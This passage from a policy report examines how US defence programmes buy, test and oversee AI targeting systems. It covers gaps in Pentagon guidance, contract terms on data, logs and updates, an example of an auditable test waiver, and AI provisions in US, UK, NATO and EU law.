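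They then coded the support for each of five concerns as explicit, partial or absent. Support is explicit if the guidance includes a direct requirement, a named role, a trigger for a decision or specified content. It is partial if the guidance is relevant but too vague for different offices to apply consistently, and absent if the office has to improvise.

| Concern | Support for the targeting system | Main gap |
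|---|---|---|
| Training data and data rights | Partial | No minimum content on the data's origin, label quality or versions, or on what the government needs for retraining |
| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific advice is in separate CDAO guidance |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its datasets, model, software and settings |
| Monitoring and retraining | Partial | No standard criteria for detecting drift, or triggers for retraining and reapproval |
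| Human oversight | Partial | No required document or review to confirm that operators can supervise and override the system |

The same guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner, which follows fixed rules and so has no training data to trace and no model to drift. This suggests that the gaps come from the demands of AI rather than from general vagueness in the pathway.

None of the five ratings was "absent", so an office could usually find some relevant advice. But an "explicit" rating doesn't mean the advice is mandatory. Lugo and Davis gave testing its rating only because they counted CDAO's guidance along with the general rules for testing software. An office that never finds CDAO's guidance may write a test strategy suited to ordinary software, with little about how the model behaves as conditions change.

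The gaps also affect investigations. Lugo and Davis warn that without a record linking a release to its data and model, an office may be unable to tell whether a targeting failure came from exploited code, poisoned data, a compromised model or an untrusted component. Without a trigger for reapproval, staff may treat a retrained model as a routine software update and skip the checks it needs.

The author with defence acquisition experience did all the coding, so the ratings are one person's judgment, with no measure of whether another expert would agree. The study also covers only the planning phase of an invented programme, so it can't show what real offices do or how well their systems work. Lugo and Davis say the findings may apply less to simpler office tools such as GenAI.mil, or to autonomous systems unlike their example.

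The study's list of 20 documents also leaves out the Pentagon's AI test manual, which took effect 11 months before the list was compiled. The manual requires a retraining plan and criteria that trigger further testing, so support for retraining is probably stronger than the study suggests. But the omission illustrates the study's point that guidance is scattered, since a busy programme office could overlook the same document.

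GAO found a similar problem in weapon programmes generally in its December 2025 review of weapons testing. The services' own test policies generally went no further than department-wide policy in adopting good practices. The acquisition and test strategies of the programmes it examined didn't reflect those practices either, so the gaps in department-wide policy had carried through to the documents that programme staff work from.

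Lugo and Davis recommend creating an AI branch of the software pathway. Programmes on that branch would add an annex about their data, define triggers for retraining and rollback, and keep a mandatory record linking data versions to model weights. A programme office can write the same content into its own strategy and contract without waiting for the Pentagon to change the pathway.

### What to agree before signing

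A vendor has the most reason to accept a condition while it is still competing for the contract. After signing, the government may have to pay for every extra file or test, or do without.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 purchases by four agencies. Four of the purchases were military: Maven, an Air Force chatbot, a targeting aid for an Army combat vehicle, and the Army's Project Linchpin, which provides AI infrastructure and testing services. GAO analysed 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials responsible.

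The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements, because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. Officials later found that they couldn't hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables. They have since added performance requirements and more specific terms on data rights to follow-on contracts. Maven's officials also gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger purchases.

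The disaster agency FEMA couldn't share one model's damage assessments with federal and state partners because it hadn't obtained the necessary data rights. For a second system, it used an existing contract to meet a deadline, but that contract limited the terms FEMA could add, so the agency couldn't require the vendor to test the system after the award.

An agency can also receive AI under a contract that has no AI terms. The General Services Administration bought maintenance-tracking software, and the vendor added a chatbot that the agency hadn't asked for. If a vendor did the same with targeting software, a unit could receive a language model under a contract written for a map display. The contract should therefore require the vendor to get the government's written approval before adding any AI feature.

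GAO's sample can't show how common these problems are, and most of the evidence comes from officials' own accounts. The cases are still useful for deciding what to negotiate. The periods below are suggestions for a targeting system.

| Subject | What the contract should provide | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Access to training and test data, labelling instructions and lineage records, with a list of anything withheld | Testers can't check for gaps or leaks between datasets |
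| Models | A copy of the weights for the government, or a copy in escrow | Nobody can rerun the version involved in an accident |
| Logs | Government ownership of inputs, outputs and logs, with the right to share them with investigators and allies | An inquiry has to ask the vendor's permission to use evidence |
| Updates | 30 days' notice of changes to the model, hidden instructions, filters or compression, with the old version available until the government accepts the new one | Operators receive a model that nobody has tested for them |
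| Testing | Government tests before award, before each update and in service, using data the vendor can't see | The vendor's own scores are the only evidence |
| Retention | Logs and retired models kept for five years, and an immediate halt to deletion on request | Evidence disappears before a complaint arrives |
| Investigations | Records and qualified engineers within 72 hours, and access for independent investigators | The vendor decides how much help to give |

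These terms also have to cover subcontractors. A contract with Palantir for Maven, for example, wouldn't by itself oblige Anthropic to keep Claude's logs or answer investigators. The main contractor has to include matching terms in its agreements with subcontractors, and the government should see those terms before signing.

Programmes can borrow contract terms from the White House budget office's April 2025 guidance on buying AI. According to Lugo and Davis, the guidance supports continued monitoring, independent evaluation, rollback, and performance standards that new versions must meet before deployment. GAO notes that it also calls for independent evaluations to use data that the vendor can't access. But the guidance exempts AI acquired as part of a national security system, a category that includes command-and-control software and software integral to a weapon. These terms would therefore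 normally be voluntary for a targeting programme, so Lugo and Davis's assessment of support for monitoring is somewhat generous.

The type of agreement also matters. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed other transaction agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. Such agreements are generally exempt from the main federal purchasing rules. They can include every term in the table, but the programme office can't rely on the standard rules to supply them.

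Vendors may charge heavily for the terms the government wants. The Army rejected proposals to license the AI for its XM-30 combat vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. Those prices covered only use of the software, but similar pricing for inspection could make access to a model unaffordable. A programme can ask vendors to price each term separately, so that it knows how much it would save by giving up escrow or a longer retention period.

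Every contract term also needs a consequence for not meeting it. For example, the buyer might hold back 10% of the price until an independent technician has rebuilt the system from the delivered files. If any files are missing, the vendor then has a reason to find them while its engineers still remember the project.

### A waiver that can be audited

Even a well-prepared programme may have to release a system before it finishes testing. The waiver should then let someone outside the programme check who accepted the risk, what they knew and whether the missing test took place. A programme can propose an expiry date in its waiver request even if the Barrier Removal Board doesn't ask for one.

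Suppose version 3.3 of the truck detector is due for release in November, but the test range has no snow until January. Version 3.1 passed its snow trials last winter. The completed waiver might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and date | Waiver 27, signed 2 November 2026, for release on 9 November |
| Signatory | Major General R. Hale, with a copy of the order giving the general authority to waive this test |
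| System | Truck detector 3.3, baseline 52, with the hash of the model file |
| Test omitted | Test 14 in the approved plan, 60 trials in snow with trained operators |
| Reason | No snow on the range before the release date; units need the better recognition of camouflaged trucks |
| Evidence so far | Eight varied trials with recorded snow video and no failures |
| Remaining risk | The detector may label civilian vehicles as military trucks |
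| Limits on use | No strike proposals from version 3.3 when snow covers the ground; units use version 3.1 instead |
| Postponed test | 11 to 22 January 2027, with range, aircraft and operators booked; test leader Captain L. Moreno |
| Pass mark | No failures in 60 trials |
| Expiry | 12 February 2027 |
| If the test fails or doesn't happen | All units return to version 3.1 on the expiry date |
| Recipients | Every commander whose unit has version 3.3, each of whom confirms the limits in writing |

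The entry for existing evidence stops anyone from describing the detector as "tested in snow". Eight trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 31%, with 95% confidence. Even 60 trials without a failure in January would lower that limit only to 4.9%, so the signatory must also decide whether 60 are enough for a system that proposes strikes.

An auditor can check nearly every line of this waiver. They can confirm that it was signed before the release, that its hash matches the model on the units' machines, and that the range has a booking for January. They can also compare the decision log with weather records to confirm that version 3.3 produced no strike proposals on snowy days.

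The programme manager shouldn't sign the waiver, because he or she has a reason to approve it. The general in the example could also be under pressure to deliver, but a named officer has to consider how the decision will look after an accident. In an emergency, the general could approve the waiver by phone and sign it the next day. The form should then show the times of both the approval and the signature, so nobody mistakes the signature for the original decision.

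Renewals need more scrutiny than the first request. If the January test slips, the programme should have to explain why and get approval from someone more senior. Otherwise, staff could keep renewing the waiver until version 3.3 is obsolete. A register of all open waivers would also reveal wider problems. A programme that has already extended seven of its 12 waivers probably has an unrealistic test schedule.

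The register also helps officials see how waivers combine. One official might waive the snow trials and another the trials with a jammed video link. Each may have accepted a modest risk, but a unit could then fight in snow under jamming, a combination neither official considered. Someone should review all of a system's open waivers together before approving another.

### What US law requires

The statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* requires major weapon programmes to complete initial operational testing and holds them at low-rate production until they do. But it doesn't cover a command that buys a language model by subscription.

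Congress sets most new military policy through an annual defence authorisation act. President Trump signed the act for fiscal 2026 on 18 December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). The act created an alternative test pathway for new capabilities, which the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* lists among its main technology measures. War on the Rocks says certain software and fast-moving programmes may use the pathway but are not guaranteed access. A programme that gets access should record which ordinary tests the alternative replaces, because reviewers may otherwise assume those tests were skipped.

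The 2026 act also has many AI provisions, mostly in Title XV. One of them, section 1533, requires the department to set up a team to assess and oversee AI models. Individual programmes have no test to run under section 1533 until the team produces its framework.

The fiscal 2027 act was still a bill on 8 December 2026, when the House committee released a final text of 4,110 pages. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reported that the House Rules Committee planned to meet on it the next day. The Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a measure to keep the government funded. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year since 1961, so some version is likely to become law. But in July, a vote to begin debate on the Senate's own bill failed by 50 to 46 (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026).

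The December text appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Section 212 deals with DOT&E's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. The title of the section in the House's June version mentioned only the deputies. Adding the reports matters because the department has taken the unclassified ones off its website.

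Section 217 covers a test and evaluation repository and regional test hubs, under the office that manages the Pentagon's test facilities. An earlier version of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* required the repository but only authorised the hubs, so the department could legally have chosen not to create any. Section 218 revises the previous year's alternative test pathway, so programmes using that pathway should compare the two texts if the bill passes.

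A pilot programme in the June House bill, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would have helped investigators more directly. It covered technology to verify that a human had authorised "consequential actions" and to identify that person. The list of research and testing provisions in the December text no longer includes the pilot. Even if it had survived, it would have tested the technology without requiring every targeting system to use it.

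June's *Senate Bill 4784* (Bill Sponsor, 2026) took a different approach to the software pathway. Section 802 would withhold some funds until the Pentagon reported on how it was implementing the pathway and revised its approach. A duty to report doesn't improve a test by itself, but withholding money gives the Pentagon a financial reason not to delay. Without one, a report can easily be late, as DOT&E's report on its reorganisation was.

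The Arms Control Association reported that senators on the same committee also wanted to put the review process for autonomous weapons into law. The Senate bill didn't put those rules in its research and testing title, so anyone checking whether they survived has to read the later titles of the December text. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, had urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the bill.

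A programme lawyer reading the final act should note who must comply and by when. "The Secretary shall" creates a duty for the department, while "the Secretary may" leaves the choice open. Neither phrase binds a vendor until the department puts the requirement into a purchasing rule or a contract.

### Britain, NATO and the European Union

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication 936, on dependable AI, in November 2024. Its directive part is mandatory within the ministry, unlike the Pentagon's developmental testing guidebook. It also calls for senior officers responsible for AI in the main parts of the ministry, so an investigator has a named person to ask about a missing assessment. But it is ministry policy rather than an act of Parliament, and the ministry can revise it. A supplier's duties depend mainly on what the ministry writes into each contract.

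NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including traceability, reliability and governability. In its revised 2024 strategy, it called for an alliance-wide network for testing AI. Member states still buy and approve most of their own systems, so the same principle can lead to different tests and records in each country. When NATO bought a version of Maven for its operational command in March 2025, it said the purchase had taken only six months from the time it set out the requirement. Allies that share a targeting system need to agree on who keeps its logs and which country's investigators may read them.

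The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on documentation, logging and human oversight, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Lugo and Davis cite the act as an example of turning broad principles into requirements for suppliers. Armed forces can copy its wording into contracts, but they can't rely on the act itself to bind a supplier of purely military software.

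The act can still help a military buyer indirectly. Companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe must prepare technical documentation and publish a summary of the models' training content. If the military version comes from the same model, the buyer can ask for those documents, and supplying them would take the vendor little extra work. The vendor would still have to explain what it changed for the military.

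### Does more paperwork make anyone safer?

Critics of these requirements can point out that filling out a form does not prevent a model from mistaking a bus for a truck. Every document takes time from people who could be testing the system or training operators, and the paperwork can add to the delays that Hegseth considers dangerous. A long list of requirements can also reward offices for the quality of their writing more than the quality of their testing.

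Some of GAO's evidence supports this. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that contracts under the ordinary purchasing rules could take two years to award, partly because approval could take up to a year, and that by then agencies were no longer buying innovation. FEMA's choice of an existing contract was also understandable, since the ordinary process would have missed its deadlines.

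But FEMA's shortcut also meant it lost the right to require later testing, and Maven's fast start left officials unable to enforce weekly deliveries. Neither GAO nor Lugo and Davis measured how many hours the missing requirements would have taken or how many failures they would have prevented. The evidence shows agencies lose useful powers when they leave terms out of a contract, but it doesn't show that a longer contract makes a system safer.

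A better response to the objection is to require fewer records and enforce them. Suppose a programme must produce 40 documents at 15 hours each, or 600 hours, and nobody reads most of them. It could instead keep six records: the configuration baseline, the test report, the register of waivers, the operators' certification results, the decision log and the contract's access terms. At 30 hours each to set up, plus 60 hours for independent checks, these would take 240 hours. The real figures will vary, but a programme can measure its own before deciding what to drop.

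Software can enforce some of these requirements almost instantly. The installer could block any model whose hash doesn't appear in a signed test report or a current waiver. A commander who urgently needs an untested model could still use it after signing a waiver. Staff would have less reason to write a reassuring document after the release, because it would no longer get the model installed on the unit's machines.

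Standard contract terms would save time too. Officials told GAO that they had to work out how to buy AI on their own and wanted approved wording they could reuse. None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases, though the Pentagon agreed to start. If Pentagon lawyers negotiate terms on logs and updates once, each new programme can begin with those terms and negotiate only the exceptions.

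If the programme keeps only a small set of records, a future inquiry may need a document it decided not to keep. Enforcement can also become a formality if officials approve every waiver. To judge whether a requirement is worth keeping, the programme can ask what would happen if the record were missing on release day. If nobody would delay the release, limit the system's use or sign a waiver, the programme should either give someone the power to take one of those steps or stop asking for the record.
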